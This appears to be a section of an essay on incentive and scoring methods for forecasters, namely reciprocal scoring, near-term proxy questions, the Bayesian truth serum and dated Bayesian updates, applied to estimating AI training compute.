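In the second study, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how many American Covid-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Despite this agreement, their forecasts of total deaths were too low. Their pooled median for 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of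 September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't.

The main objection to using reciprocal scoring for training compute is that it can reward shared errors. Forecasters on both teams would read the same leaks and the same Epoch AI estimates, and each would know that the others had read them. If those sources were three times too high, both teams would repeat the error and earn excellent scores because their forecasts matched, while a forecaster who worked out the right figure and submitted it would lose money.

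Scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters is more useful for judging the forecasters than for judging their forecasts. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, these scores identify skill almost as well as scores based on real outcomes. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include them among five kinds of measure for finding good forecasters when questions won't resolve for years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend them as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

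Asking short-term questions alongside long-term ones can give long-term forecasts some accountability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on long-term risks to humanity with 169 participants. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. A tournament on training compute could likewise add questions about open models and data centres. Accurate answers to these would make a forecaster's view of closed models more credible, but would not prove it.

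### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a page by a research group there, explains that these predictions reveal what people know about other people's knowledge. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

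score for an answer = ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share for each answer is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it. Suppose 100 people say whether a model passed 10^27 FLOP, and 35 say Yes. Each of those 35 predicts that 30 percent of the group will say Yes, and each of the other 65 predicts that 16 percent will. The geometric mean is 20 percent for Yes and 79 percent for No, so a Yes scores ln(0.35 / 0.20) = 0.56 and a No scores ln(0.65 / 0.79) = −0.19. Yes scores higher, although most people said No, because more people chose it than the group predicted. A further term rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

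This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who believes Yes expects more Yes answers than the group as a whole does, and so expects Yes to be surprisingly common. The proof applies only to a large group whose members would all draw the same conclusions from the same information.

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the method mainly by asking whether people recognised certain items. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) tested it on a larger scale in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, and Karger and colleagues summarise the result as more honest answers in online surveys. An honest opinion about a secret training run can still be wrong, unlike an honest answer about one's own tastes or habits. If a false leak convinces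 more people than the group expects, the false answer becomes surprisingly common, and the truth serum rewards it.

### Changing a belief before the verdict

Evidence too weak to settle a question can still be a good reason to change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent probability that a certain model took at least 10^27 FLOP. An engineer then says on a podcast that the run lasted about four months. The forecaster thinks there was a 60 percent chance of hearing such a remark if the model passed the threshold and a 30 percent chance if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

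(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.42 = 57 percent

The forecaster should now say 57 percent, but a grader who agreed and recorded a Yes would have a 43 percent chance of being wrong. Three more independent clues of the same strength would raise the probability to 91 percent, enough for a Yes under the rules above. Three articles quoting the same podcast would not raise it, because they are not independent.

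Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models likewise justified lower estimates for the Opus models but couldn't resolve a question about any one of them.

The record should keep each forecast with its date. If a forecaster said 40 percent for 100 days and 57 percent for the next 200, and the answer turns out to be Yes, the two forecasts score 0.36 and 0.18, and the average over the 300 days is 0.24. Replacing the 40 percent with 57 percent would improve the average to 0.18 and give the forecaster credit for something they didn't yet know.
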